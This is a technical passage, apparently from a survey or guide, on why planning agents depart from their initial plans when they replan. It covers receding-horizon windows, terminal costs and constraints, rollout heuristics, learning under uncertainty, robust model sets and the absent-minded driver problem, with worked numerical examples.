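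This is because the best policy for a fixed number of steps generally depends on how many steps remain (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025, *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*). A plan with a five-step window follows the best rule for five remaining steps, then for four, and so on down to one. An agent that replans at every step always has five steps left in its window, so it always uses the rule for five. The length of the window doesn't matter if the planner's terminal cost equals the true lowest cost of everything after the window.

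### A reward put off forever

In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can either wait or stop and collect a reward at each step. Stopping after t delays gives a reward of (t + 1)/(t + 2), which grows towards 1 but never reaches it.

| Delays before stopping | Reward | Value from the start, discounted by 0.9 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.583 |

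An agent with a two-step window counts rewards at this step and the next equally and ignores everything later. At the start, it can stop now for a reward of 1/2 or at the next step for 2/3, so it plans to wait once and then stop. One step later, it can stop now for 2/3 or at the next step for 3/4, so it waits again. Because the reward for stopping is always larger at the next step, the agent always plans to stop then but never does, and it receives no reward.

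A geometric discounter with a factor of 0.9 waits only if

0.9 × (t + 2)/(t + 3) > (t + 1)/(t + 2),

which simplifies to (t + 2)² < 10. This is true for t = 0 and t = 1 and false from t = 2 onwards, so the agent stops after two delays and collects 3/4.

If the designer wanted the geometric objective and added the two-step window to save computation, the window changed the objective, because equal weights on a window that moves with the agent fail the test for discount weights. Lengthening the window wouldn't help, because an agent that counts the next hundred steps equally plans to stop at the hundredth and puts that off in the same way. Keeping the 0.9 discount inside the two-step window would solve the problem, because the discount penalizes delay and two steps are enough for the agent to make exactly the comparison above.

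The same thing can happen in trained systems. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller to reach goals by planning inside a learned model of its environment. In one simulated task, the controller had to push a T-shaped object into a target position. Each plan had five segments, and the training objective mostly scored how close the object would be to the goal after the fifth. The controller succeeded in 88% of 50 trials when it executed whole plans, but in only 52% when it replanned after every segment.

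They suspected a bug at first, because frequent replanning isn't supposed to hurt. They ruled out unlucky random seeds, errors in the learned model and a shortage of time, among other explanations. Quadrupling the number of steps allowed made no difference. The cause was that each replan moved the deadline five segments later, so the controller kept approaching the goal without arriving. They call this *horizon-reset procrastination*. By their estimate, each replan removed about 42% of the remaining distance (in the model's internal units) but added a constant 0.041. The distance therefore settled at about 0.097, apparently too far to count as success.

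For a goal one segment away, the objective gave the same score to a plan that reached the goal immediately and stayed there as to one that approached it gradually over all five segments. Bansal and colleagues changed the objective to score the distance to the goal at the time when the training data had reached it. Success rose to 94% with replanning after every segment and stayed at 88% with whole plans, a gap too small to mean much over 50 trials. Like the original controller, a standard search method did worse with frequent replanning, succeeding 34% of the time when it replanned after every segment and 90% when it executed whole plans. It evaluated 45,000 predicted transitions for each plan, compared with 20 for the controller, so extensive search alone evidently doesn't prevent the problem.

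### Terminal costs, terminal constraints and longer windows

A terminal cost brings the future beyond the window back into the calculation. It doesn't have to be exact. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a condition under which the agent's total cost stays finite, which in an ordinary control problem means that it reaches its target. Write J(x) for the terminal cost at state x, ℓ(x, u) for the cost of taking action u there, and x′ for the state that follows. Then every state must satisfy

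J(x) ≥ min over actions u of [ ℓ(x, u) + J(x′) ].

In other words, at least one action must reduce the estimate by at least as much as the action costs. An estimate that meets this condition is never lower than the true optimal cost. The cost of following any policy that reaches the target from everywhere, however wasteful, is one such estimate.

A terminal constraint deals with a different failure, in which the agent gets into a position with no acceptable way out. Suppose a cart on a track moves as many cells per step as its speed, which can change by at most 1 between steps. It is travelling at speed 4, five free cells from a wall. A planner with a two-step window finds an acceptable plan, slowing to 3 and then to 2, which uses all five cells. After the first step, the cart is at speed 3 with two free cells left. Even the hardest braking now takes 2 + 1 = 3 cells, so the cart will hit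 the wall. The planner's model was exact, but its window did not include the collision until the cart could no longer avoid it.

The designer can prevent this by requiring every plan to end with the cart at a standstill. Stopping from speed 4 takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells and a planning window of at least four steps, so the planner would have rejected any plan that left the cart at that speed with only five free cells ahead. More generally, the designer can require every plan to end in a *safe set*, a group of states from each of which some known backup action keeps the agent inside the set without breaking any limits.

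This gives the planner *recursive feasibility*: if it can find a plan that respects all the limits today, it can find one tomorrow. The argument takes today's plan and shifts it by one step:

- Today's plan is u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}. It respects the limits and ends in the safe set.
- The agent carries out u₀. Because the model is exact, it arrives where it expected to, and the remaining N − 1 actions still respect the limits and still end in the safe set.
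- Adding the backup action at the end gives N actions again, and the new last state is also in the safe set.

For the cart, the backup action is to stay where it is. The planner only needs to keep the shifted plan available, so that a new search always has a plan to return. It can still choose a different plan.

The same shift also limits the cost. Suppose the backup action always lowers the terminal cost by at least as much as the action costs. Then the shifted plan costs no more than today's plan minus the step that the agent has just paid for. Tomorrow's best plan is at least as cheap as the shifted one, so

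V(x₁) ≤ V(x₀) − ℓ(x₀, u₀),

where V is the cost of the best plan, including the terminal cost. Adding this up over the whole run shows that the agent never pays more than its first plan predicted. It may depart from that plan at every step, but the departures can't raise the total.

Safe sets are often hard to construct from theory. *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* (Li, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) instead builds one from the record of an earlier successful run. The recorded states form a safe set because the recorded action at each one leads to the next. The remaining cost from each state is the cost the earlier run incurred from that point on. A planner that must end each plan at one of these states does at least as well as the earlier run. But the agent has to be able to reach the set within its window, which excludes some starting positions it could otherwise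 have handled.

A longer window reduces the need for either remedy, but computation grows rapidly with its length, and the worst case improves slowly. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), which is about agents built on language models, analyzes an agent that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps and counts later rewards as zero. The paper shows that the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one can grow in proportion to H/(k + 1). The worst environments place each important reward just beyond the window. In a task of 100 steps, the ratio is 20 for an agent that looks four steps ahead and 10 for one that looks nine steps ahead.

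### How much a short window can cost

In a control problem without any terminal cost or constraint, an agent can measure how well its window is working while it runs. Let ℓ(n) be the cost of the step it takes at time n, which must be positive everywhere except at the target. Let V_N(n) be the lowest predicted cost of the next N steps from its position at time n, and let V_∞ be the lowest possible cost of the whole task from the start. Pannek and Worthmann look for a number α, greater than 0 and at most 1, such that at every step

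V_N(n) − V_N(n + 1) ≥ α × ℓ(n).

If there is one, then

total cost actually paid ≤ V_N(0)/α ≤ V_∞/α.

This follows from summing the first inequality over the whole run. The left side is then at most V_N(0), and the right side is α times the total cost. V_N(0) can't exceed V_∞ because it leaves out all costs after the first N steps. The total cost is therefore at most V_∞/α, which is 25% above the optimum when α is 0.8.

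If the window covered the whole task, the predicted cost would fall at each step by exactly the cost of that step, and α would be 1. A shorter window adds one new step at its far end each time it moves, so the predicted cost falls by less. The requirement that every step have a positive cost excludes the stopping example, in which the agent could wait at zero cost.

An agent that fails this test may still perform well. In Pannek and Worthmann's model of an electrical generator, the controller passes with a window of 30 steps and fails at three moments with a window of 19, but the generator behaves almost identically in both cases.

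They also report that carrying out several planned actions before replanning can improve the guarantee. In their example, some sequence of actions from any state reduces the cost of a step to at most 4 × 0.6ⁿ times its current minimum after n steps. With a window of 15 steps and six actions carried out from each plan, the guaranteed α is 0.294. An agent that replans at every step needs a window of 25 steps to reach 0.275. Carrying out about half of each plan gives the best guarantee.

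These guarantees are weak, since an α of 0.294 allows the agent's cost to reach 3.4 times the optimum. A guarantee can also improve without the agent behaving any better. Pannek and Worthmann (2011), in *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, describe a simple linear system with a three-step window in which the inequality fails from some starting points when applied to single steps, but holds from all of them when applied over pairs of steps. The controller replans at every step in both cases, so only the test has changed. The two-step test can succeed where the one-step test fails because a small fall in predicted cost at one step, or even a rise, can precede a larger fall at the next.

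An agent that carries out several actions without observing the results also can't correct for disturbances, so Pannek and Worthmann's algorithms check during the run whether it can replan earlier without losing the guarantee. Their result therefore gives no general reason to replan less often. Bansal and colleagues saw large practical gains from executing whole plans, but those gains disappeared when they corrected the objective.

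Perez, Sanchez and colleagues found a way to keep recursive feasibility without designing a terminal cost or a safe set by hand (*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, November 2026). Their planner adds M steps to the end of the window and multiplies their cost by a weight λ. It optimises this tail together with the rest of the window, and the tail serves as a terminal cost.

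The method needs the inequality above to hold for an M-step window only in a region Ω near the target. β is the highest M-step cost of any state in Ω. Inside Ω, the unweighted tail might fall by only a fraction α of each step's cost, so the weight λ must be at least 1/α to make the weighted tail fall by at least the full cost.

No constraint requires the plan to reach Ω within its first N steps, so the proof has to show that it does. Let d be a positive number no greater than the cost of any step outside Ω. Perez and colleagues prove that if the best plan is outside Ω after N steps, it was outside Ω the whole time. Such a plan costs at least d for each of the first N steps and more than λβ for the tail. So if the best plan from some state costs no more than Nd + λβ, it reaches Ω within N steps, and the shifting argument guarantees a feasible plan at every later step.

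Raising λ enlarges the set of starting states for which this works, until it includes practically every state from which the agent can reach Ω in N steps. But the guarantee only limits the agent's total cost to λ times the optimum. In their numerical example, with N = 10, M = 6 and α = 0.76, the smallest permitted λ is 1.31, which limits the cost to 31% above the optimum. They also plot the larger regions for λ up to 10,000. At 10,000 the agent will still reach the target, but the bound on its cost is useless, although its actual cost may be much lower. Like the other guarantees in this part, this one assumes an exact model and no randomness.

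### Rollout and the consistency of the heuristic

Another way to save computation is to consider every possible next action but only one continuation of each. *Rollout* does this with a *heuristic*, a fast but imperfect method of completing a plan from any point. For each possible next action, the agent uses the heuristic to complete the plan and calculates the total cost. It takes the action with the lowest total, then repeats the process from the new state.

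Bertsekas (2020), in *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm*, describes a company deciding which of several candidate sites to open. The heuristic is to open all the sites that are still undecided. Rollout takes the sites in order and, for each one, compares the cost of serving all the customers with and without it. The result never costs more than opening every site. Instead of numerical costs, rollout can use a person or program that ranks any two complete plans, as long as the rankings are transitive.

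Whether rollout always improves on the heuristic depends on what the heuristic does when the agent restarts it partway through. Bertsekas uses two definitions.

A heuristic is *sequentially consistent* if, whenever it produces a path, restarting it from the next point on that path produces the rest of the same path. Any fixed policy has this property because it always does the same thing in the same situation, but a randomised search may not, because it can find a good path once and miss it the next time.

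A heuristic is *sequentially improving* if trying every next action and restarting the heuristic after each one always turns up a plan at least as good as the one the heuristic already had. To put this in symbols, let y be the path so far and H(y) the total cost of y plus the heuristic's completion of it. Then, for every y,

min over next actions u of H(y followed by u) ≤ H(y).

Sequential consistency implies sequential improvement. Rollout tries the heuristic's own next action among others, and a consistent heuristic then completes the plan exactly as before, for a total cost of H(y). The minimum over all the actions tried is therefore at most H(y).

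With a sequentially improving heuristic, rollout never costs more than the heuristic alone. Let y₀ be the start and y₁, y₂, …, y_K the successive paths that rollout builds in a task of K steps. At each step, rollout picks the extension with the lowest H, so the inequality above gives H(y_{k+1}) ≤ H(y_k). Chaining these together,

H(y_K) ≤ H(y_{K−1}) ≤ … ≤ H(y₀).

The left side is the cost of the path that rollout took, since nothing remains to complete, and the right side is the cost of the heuristic's original plan. *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?* (Yue and Al Kontar, 2020) proves the corresponding result for expected rewards when outcomes are random.

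If the heuristic isn't sequentially improving, replanning can lead to a worse path than the one the heuristic first found. Suppose that from the start the heuristic finds a path through A with a total cost of 8. Rollout tries both A and B, and from B the heuristic finds a path with a total cost of 5, so the agent goes to B, where it can choose C or D. The path with a cost of 5 runs through D, but when the agent restarts the heuristic at C and D, it finds paths with total costs of 9 through C and 10 through D.

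| | Ordinary rollout | Fortified rollout |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: 8 through A, 5 through B | Goes to B | Goes to B and stores the path with a cost of 5 |
| At B: 9 through C, 10 through D | Goes to C | Rejects both and follows the stored path to D |
| Final cost, if the heuristic finds nothing better later | 9 | 5 |

Ordinary rollout ends with an objective value of 9, worse than the 8 it would have reached without replanning. The objective and the model stay the same throughout. The result is worse because the agent did not keep a better path it had already found.

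*Fortified rollout* stores the best complete plan found so far. It accepts a new plan only if that plan's cost is no higher than the stored plan's, and otherwise takes the next step of the stored plan. The stored plan starts as the heuristic's path and its cost never rises, so the final cost is never higher than the heuristic's, even if the heuristic is not sequentially improving. In the example, the agent goes to D even though D scored worse in the latest search.

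Fortified rollout also keeps the agent from getting stuck. If the heuristic can't find a feasible completion, the agent can still follow the stored plan, just as it can follow the shifted plan in receding-horizon control. Li and colleagues make this connection precise by treating receding-horizon control as a form of rollout in which the terminal cost is the cost of following an existing policy. They then derive recursive feasibility from sequential improvement.

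Storing a single path works only if the agent can predict where its actions will lead. In a random environment, it would need to store a policy and compare expected costs. Even then, an unlucky outcome could raise the cost of the stored policy without any fault in the planner.

The agent's predicted costs are also useful for diagnosis. At each replan, an observer can add the cost already incurred to the predicted cost of the rest of the task. If the model is exact, the environment isn't random and the plans run to the end of the task, this total should never rise. In the example it rises from 5 to 9 at B, which shows that the planner failed to keep a better plan it had already found.

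This check doesn't catch procrastination. The agent with the two-step window first predicts a reward of 2/3, then 3/4, then 4/5, so its predictions keep improving while it collects nothing. An observer can detect this from the predicted finishing time, which is always one step away. Another test is to change how many actions the agent carries out before it replans. If its success rate changes as much as it did for Bansal and colleagues' first controller, the objective inside the window is worth examining.

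### When replanning with more computation beats the original plan

When a bounded agent replans, it can spend extra computation on the situation it is actually in. The plan it chooses will be at least as good as the original if it keeps the original as a candidate and evaluates both the original and the new plan to the end of the task, using the same correct model.

The improvement can be large in game-playing programs. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, has a trained policy that can choose a move instantly. According to Bertsekas, that policy is too inaccurate to play directly, so the program searches many moves ahead from the current position and uses a trained evaluation of the positions at the end of the search, much like a receding-horizon controller with a terminal cost. Rollout was a main reason for the strength of the 1996 version of TD-Gammon,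 a backgammon program. Bertsekas explains such gains by noting that rollout is one round of policy iteration, a method that repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy, and that the first round often brings a large improvement.

*Depth or Description?* (2026) proves that when the model is exact and the agent may stop at any time, rollout does at least as well as its heuristic at every search depth. This does not guarantee that a deeper search does at least as well as a shallower one, and the paper constructs an example in which looking further ahead gives a worse result. In this example, the agent must identify an item by asking four questions about its five yes-or-no features, and it replans after each answer.

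| Questions the planner looks ahead | Accuracy predicted at the start | Accuracy achieved after four questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24/29 | 29/29 |
| 3 | 27/29 | 28/29 |

The planner that looks three questions ahead predicts a better result than the planner with the shorter window, but gets a worse one. Neither plans for all four questions it will ask, and the shorter window happens to lead to a better set of questions. This example has no modelling errors and no approximation inside the window.

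*Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) describes the known cases like this as artificial and apparently rare in practice. It also warns that a rollout which cuts the heuristic off early may do worse than the heuristic alone. In games, *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites earlier research that traced the problem to three features: many available moves, neighbouring positions with unrelated values, and an evaluation that can distinguish only a few levels of quality. Chess as a whole doesn't have the problem, although some of its sub-games do. A designer who finds these features in a task should test several search depths rather than assume the deepest is best.

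A wrong model makes deep search riskier, because every further step relies on another prediction. Yue and Al Kontar studied this in *Bayesian optimisation*, where an agent looks for the best setting of some process by running a limited number of expensive experiments. They compare the gain from looking further ahead with a bound on the model's error. Let φ(i) be the gain from taking the i-th step ahead into account, γ the discount factor, e the largest error the model can make at one step, and R the number of steps remaining. By their rule, a window of j steps is worthwhile if

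φ(2) + γφ(3) + … + γ^(j−2) φ(j) > e × (1 − γ^R)/(1 − γ).

Suppose γ is 0.9, ten steps remain, and each further step adds a gain of 0.3. If the error is at most 0.1, the right side is 0.65. The left side is 0.57 for a three-step window and 0.81 for a four-step window, so the agent should look four steps ahead. If the error can be as large as 0.5, the right side is 3.26. The left side cannot exceed 3, so the agent should look only one step ahead.

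The right side doesn't increase with the length of the window, so the rule finds the shortest window worth using but doesn't show when a window is too long. Yue and Al Kontar suggest setting a separate upper limit and falling back to one step if no window within it qualifies.

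## Check what the agent will learn, forget or have replaced

An agent with a consistent objective and a thorough planner may still depart from its initial policy because its knowledge has changed by the time it acts. Whether it departs depends on how its knowledge changed.

| What changed | Does a replanner depart from the best initial policy? |
|---|---|
| The agent learned something its model allowed for, and its planner took the prospect of learning into account | No, except between ties |
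| The agent learned, or could have learned, something its model allowed for, but its planner ignored that prospect | Often |
| The agent adopted a model it had not considered, or someone replaced its model | Often |
| The agent forgot something | Sometimes |

### Learning that the agent expects

An agent chooses between two options in each of ten rounds. The safe option pays 0.5 every time. With probability 0.4, the risky option pays 1 every time, and otherwise it pays 0 every time. The agent can find out which only by trying the risky option.

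The best policy tries the risky option in the first round. If it yields a reward, the agent stays with it, and if not, the agent takes the safe option for the remaining nine rounds. The expected total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7. Suppose the first try yields nothing and the agent replans. It compares 4.5 from the safe option with 0 from the risky one and switches to the safe one. The policy already specified this switch, so the agent, like the driver who finds the bridge closed, changes course without diverging from it.

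This holds for any Bayesian agent that plans over policies. Write b(θ) for the probability the agent gives to a hidden fact θ. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability

b′(θ) = b(θ) × P(o | θ, a) / P(o | b, a).

The current belief and the action therefore fix the probability of every possible next belief, so we can treat the beliefs themselves, together with the number of rounds left, as the states of a larger problem. This larger problem is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action settle the odds of what comes next. Reiter and colleagues note that such a process always has a policy that is optimal from every state at once. Here, that means a policy that is optimal at every belief the agent might come to hold, and solving the problem again after an observation can't improve on it. (The result covers facts that the agent observes, not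 mathematical facts that it has yet to work out.)

An observer can check whether an agent learns this way by comparing its current belief with the probability-weighted average of the beliefs it might hold after an observation. The two must be equal. In the example, 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. An agent whose confidence predictably drifts in one direction is not updating as its own model requires.

### Learning that the planner ignores

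Many planners take in new data at every step but compare only fixed sequences of actions. Control engineers call this *open-loop feedback control*. The lecture notes *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009) describe it roughly as follows:

1. Work out a probability distribution over the current state from everything observed so far.
2. Find the fixed sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost from there to the end of the task, as if no more observations would arrive.
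3. Carry out the first action, observe the result and return to step 1.

The driver who turned off at the side road before reaching the bridge was planning like this.

The method guarantees only that its expected cost is never higher than that of the best open-loop plan. The reasoning resembles the shifting argument for receding-horizon control. After the first action, the agent can still follow the rest of the old sequence. The expected cost of those remaining actions, averaged over everything the agent might observe, is the same as before the observation. The agent switches only to a sequence with a lower expected cost given what it has observed, so replanning can reduce the expected total but can't raise it.

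This argument requires that the model is correct, that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that each sequence runs to the end of the task. The permitted actions must not depend on the state, or the old sequence might no longer be allowed. The agent must also find the best sequence, or at least keep the old one as a candidate.

*Certainty-equivalent control*, which takes less computation, replaces each uncertain quantity with a single estimate and plans as if the estimate were exact. According to the lecture notes, it can do worse than the best open-loop plan. Suppose a machine drifts by +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the damage is ten times the square of the drift. A guard that prevents the damage costs 5. The certainty-equivalent controller assumes the drift equals its average of 0, predicts no damage and leaves the guard off, so the damage is 10 every time. A planner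 that minimizes expected cost uses the guard, even if it never observes anything.

Open-loop feedback control avoids that mistake, but it fails in the ten-round problem. A fixed sequence with k risky rounds is worth 0.4k + 0.5(10 − k) = 5 − 0.1k, so the best sequence takes the safe option in every round. The agent takes the safe option and learns nothing about the risky one, so its belief is still 0.4 in the next round and it makes the same choice again.

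| Way of deciding | First choice | Total if risky pays (0.4) | Total if not (0.6) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-loop plan | Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Open-loop feedback control | Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best policy | Risky | 10 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

The guarantee holds, but only because the replanner matches the open-loop plan exactly, which also makes the failure hard to notice. An overseer who compares the agent's plans with its actions will find no discrepancy, because the agent departs only from the best policy, which its planner never considered.

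With n rounds left, trying the risky option lowers the expected reward in the current round by 0.1, but it gives a 0.4 chance of an extra 0.5 in each of the other n − 1 rounds, an expected gain of 0.2(n − 1). Trying is therefore worthwhile whenever at least two rounds remain. Never trying loses 0.2n − 0.3 in expected reward, which is 1.7 over ten rounds and 19.7 over a hundred. Over ten rounds, the best policy tries the risky option even when it probably won't pay, as long as the probability that it pays is above 1/11. Open-loop feedback control requires a probability above 1/2.

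A modest change to the planner fixes this example. For each possible next action, the agent can consider every result it might observe and find the best fixed sequence of actions to follow each one. This method is rollout with the open-loop planner as its heuristic, and it finds the value of 6.7. The method would still fail if the agent had to try the risky option twice before learning anything, because the first try would then look useless.

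### Acting in order to learn

The risky option earns a reward and produces information. Engineers say an action has a *dual effect* when it changes both the state of the system and what the agent will know about it. *Dual control* means choosing actions with both effects in mind.

In *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) worked out when this makes a lasting difference in a simple system. The agent controls a number x that it cannot see directly, and its costs are quadratic in x and in its action u. Each sensor reading is a multiple of u times x, plus noise, so larger actions give clearer readings and an action of zero gives no information about x.

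A certainty-equivalent controller sets its action to a gain K times its estimate of x. Open-loop feedback control chooses the same action here, because with linear dynamics and quadratic costs the best fixed sequence depends only on the average of the agent's belief. Both get stuck when the estimate is close to zero. The action is then also close to zero, which makes the reading mostly noise, so the estimate stays close to zero even as random disturbances keep moving x.

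Maynard-Zhang and colleagues measure the strength of the information with a number q, which is larger when the sensor is less noisy. While the estimate is near zero, its expected square is multiplied at each step by about

D² + q,

where D is the factor by which the controller would change x in one step without noise. If D is 0.5 and q is 0.4, the factor is 0.65. After ten steps, the expected square has fallen to about 1% of its initial value, and the controller is hardly using its sensor.

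They prove that three ranges of q lead to different results, with gaps between the ranges that the theorems leave open.

| Information strength q | Advantage of the best policy over an open-loop plan | Advantage of certainty-equivalent control over an open-loop plan |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Bounded, however long the task | Bounded |
| Intermediate | Grows in proportion to the length of the task | Bounded |
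| High | Grows in proportion to the length of the task | Grows in proportion to the length of the task |

In the intermediate range, a controller can obtain the growing advantage by occasionally departing from the certainty-equivalent action to get a better reading. At low q, probing helps by at most a constant. At high q, ordinary control produces enough information to be useful, though the result doesn't establish that ordinary control is optimal.

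In the classical version of the problem, the agent's actions don't affect the quality of its readings, so certainty-equivalent control is optimal and the agent has no reason to probe. This result also relies on the linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The driver at the side road would have seen the bridge without giving anything up, but still lost 1.3 by ignoring the prospect of seeing it.

### Revising or replacing the model

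Suppose the agent in the ten-round problem tries the risky option, which pays in the first three rounds and then pays nothing in the fourth. Under the agent's model, the option either always pays or never does, so this observation had probability zero. Applying Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so the rule gives no new belief.

The initial policy still covers this situation, because under it the agent keeps taking the risky option if the first try paid. But a surprise like this is a natural reason to reconsider the plan, and the agent may conclude that the option has worn out and switch to the safe one.

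| What actually happened in round four | Total if the agent keeps to its policy | Total if it switches to safe |
|---|---|---|
| The option wore out for good | 3 | 6 |
| The option failed once and then recovered | 9 | 6 |

Switching is right if permanent failure is now more likely than a single fault. An overseer can't tell from the divergence alone whether switching was an improvement, because that depends on whether the new model is better than the old one.

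If the designer had given wear a small probability in the original model, the policy would have covered it, and the same observation would have counted as expected learning.

A revision may also change the agent's actions a lot but the result very little. Suppose that, for every policy, the old and new models predict expected totals within δ of each other. If the old policy was best under the old model, it falls short of the best policy under the new model by at most 2δ, because switching models lowers the old policy's predicted total by at most δ and raises any other policy's by at most δ. An overseer should therefore judge how much a divergence matters by scoring both policies under the new model, not by counting the actions that differ.

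Bertsekas lists resilience to changing system parameters as a strength of receding-horizon control. The replanner can use the new parameters in its next calculation, whereas a stored policy still reflects the old ones. Some recent controllers also correct their own models as they run. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) distinguishes passive methods, which learn from whatever data the task produces, from active methods, which look for informative situations. It also describes Bayesian dual control, which accounts for how today's action will affect later observations, beliefs and decisions. A passive learner usually plans as if its current model will not change, so when a correction changes its plan, the cause is often that the planner did not account for learning.

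Replacing an agent's language model partway through a task is a more drastic change, and no published experiment seems to have isolated its effects. The new model can read the full record of actions and observations but may draw different conclusions from it. The initial policy could have allowed for the replacement only if the old model could predict when it would happen and what the new model would conclude.

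An experimenter could measure the divergence directly by having the old and new models each continue the task many times from the same record, then comparing the difference between the two sets of continuations with the variation within the old model's set. To separate beliefs from other causes, the experimenter could also have both models predict the results of the same actions. If their predictions agree but their actions differ, the planner or the objective probably explains the divergence.

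### Planning for the worst of several models

An agent that doesn't trust any single model can keep a set of models and choose the plan with the best worst-case result across them. When it replans, it may depart from its original plan even if the set never changes.

In Chow and Pavone's up-and-down example, the controller's worst-case cost rises from 48 to 60 after the first move, whether that move is up or down. After an upward move, the worse of its two models gives a 0.4 chance of moving up. After a downward move, the worse model gives a 0.6 chance of moving up. Before the first move, neither model is the worse one on both branches.

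A set of models is *rectangular* if it contains every combination of its members' one-step predictions, chosen separately at each history. The controller's set isn't rectangular, because it has no model that predicts 0.4 after an upward move and 0.6 after a downward one. Adding all the missing combinations gives eight models instead of two. The worst-case expected cost is then 60 before the first move as well as after it, so the reversal disappears. With a rectangular set, working out the worst case backwards one step at a time gives the worst case for the whole task, so Bellman's recursion holds again.

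| How the controller treats its uncertainty | Expected cost before the first move | Expected cost after it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of two models, same probability both times | 48 | 60 |
| Worst of the rectangular set | 60 | 60 |
| Equal initial probability on the two models, updated by Bayes' rule | 48 | 48 |

The rectangular set makes the controller consistent but also more cautious. It protects against a probability that shifts in the least favourable direction after every move, even though the designer believed the probability was constant. It also prevents learning, because the first move no longer gives any information about the second. The Bayesian controller in the bottom row is consistent without this extra caution, but the designer has to say how likely each model is.

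Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that the extra caution is unavoidable in one sense. They study *coherent* risk measures, such as conditional value at risk, each of which is equivalent to a worst case over some set of probability distributions. Making that set rectangular gives the lowest consistent, coherent measure that never understates the original risk. A designer who accepts a measure that sometimes understates the risk can get closer to the original in some cases, but working out how close a consistent measure comes is NP-hard in general. Managers who spoke to Iancu and colleagues already suspected that measures built up step by step were too conservative.

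### Forgetting what happened earlier

Suppose a software agent receives one of two kinds of job, A or B, with equal probability. It can hand the job back for a payoff of 2 or go on to a second step, where it must choose a procedure after losing its record of the job. Procedure A yields 3 on an A job, procedure B yields 4 on a B job, and the wrong procedure yields 0.

The best policy hands back A jobs, continues with B jobs and always uses procedure B, for an average of 3. But when an A job arrives, the agent can see that continuing and using procedure A would yield 3, compared with 2 for handing the job back. If it continues, it forgets both which type of job it has and that it changed its plan. Under the policy, only B jobs should reach the second step, so the agent uses procedure B and gets nothing, which lowers its average to 2.

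Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe this pattern in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. They also prove that forgetting causes no such conflict if two requirements hold. The agent must never meet two situations in the same run that it can't tell apart. And if the agent later confuses two histories that chance separated, it must have passed through the same distinguishable situations in both. The software agent breaks the second requirement because it once knew which job it had.

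But it doesn't need to remember the whole job. A one-word note of which procedure to use would raise its average to 3.5. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein make a similar point about someone who can't memorise a detailed report but can remember the action it implied.

Their best-known example breaks the first requirement. A driver leaves a bar at night and has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. Missing both exits means a night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The driver can't tell the two exits apart or remember passing the first.

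An AI system can be in this position if it starts without any record of its earlier runs. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives the example of a driving assistant that takes over whenever the human makes a major error, and notes that designers know what an artificial agent will and won't remember, which is much harder to know about people.

If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the trip is worth

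p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver could get at most 1 without randomising, by always continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that only this kind of forgetting, in which the agent can't distinguish two points on the same path, can make randomising strictly better than every fixed rule.

Now suppose the driver reaches a junction and reconsiders. Under the plan, drivers reach the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so this is the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If the driver can choose a new p for this junction and any later one, the expected payoff is

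0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3. The driver thinks switching to that value raises the payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, but a trip with p = 1/3 at every junction is worth only 1. The driver's preferences haven't changed, and they knew from the start that they would reach a junction.

The calculation is also inconsistent, because the 0.6 came from the old plan. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 should assign probability 0.75 to being at the first junction, and then the best p is 1/2. Repeating the correction leads to p = 4/9, the only policy that this kind of review leaves unchanged. Its expected payoff is about 1.19, still less than the original plan's.

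Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but don't conflict. At a junction, the driver controls only what they do there, so they should take the behaviour at the other junction as given. If the driver will continue there with probability 2/3, the two options are worth

exit now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6,

continue now: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

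The driver gains nothing by departing from the plan. In this example, 2/3 is also the only probability that passes the test.

| What the driver assumes at a junction | Probability of continuing | Value of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| The new choice applies here and later, with the old belief of 0.6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| The same, repeated until choice and belief agree | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| The choice applies only here | 2/3 | 1.33 |

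*Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches a similar diagnosis through a somewhat different analysis. Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption reasonable but not required. They ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when the same circumstances may recur. The objection is especially strong for deterministic software, which will make the same choice at both junctions if its inputs are the same.

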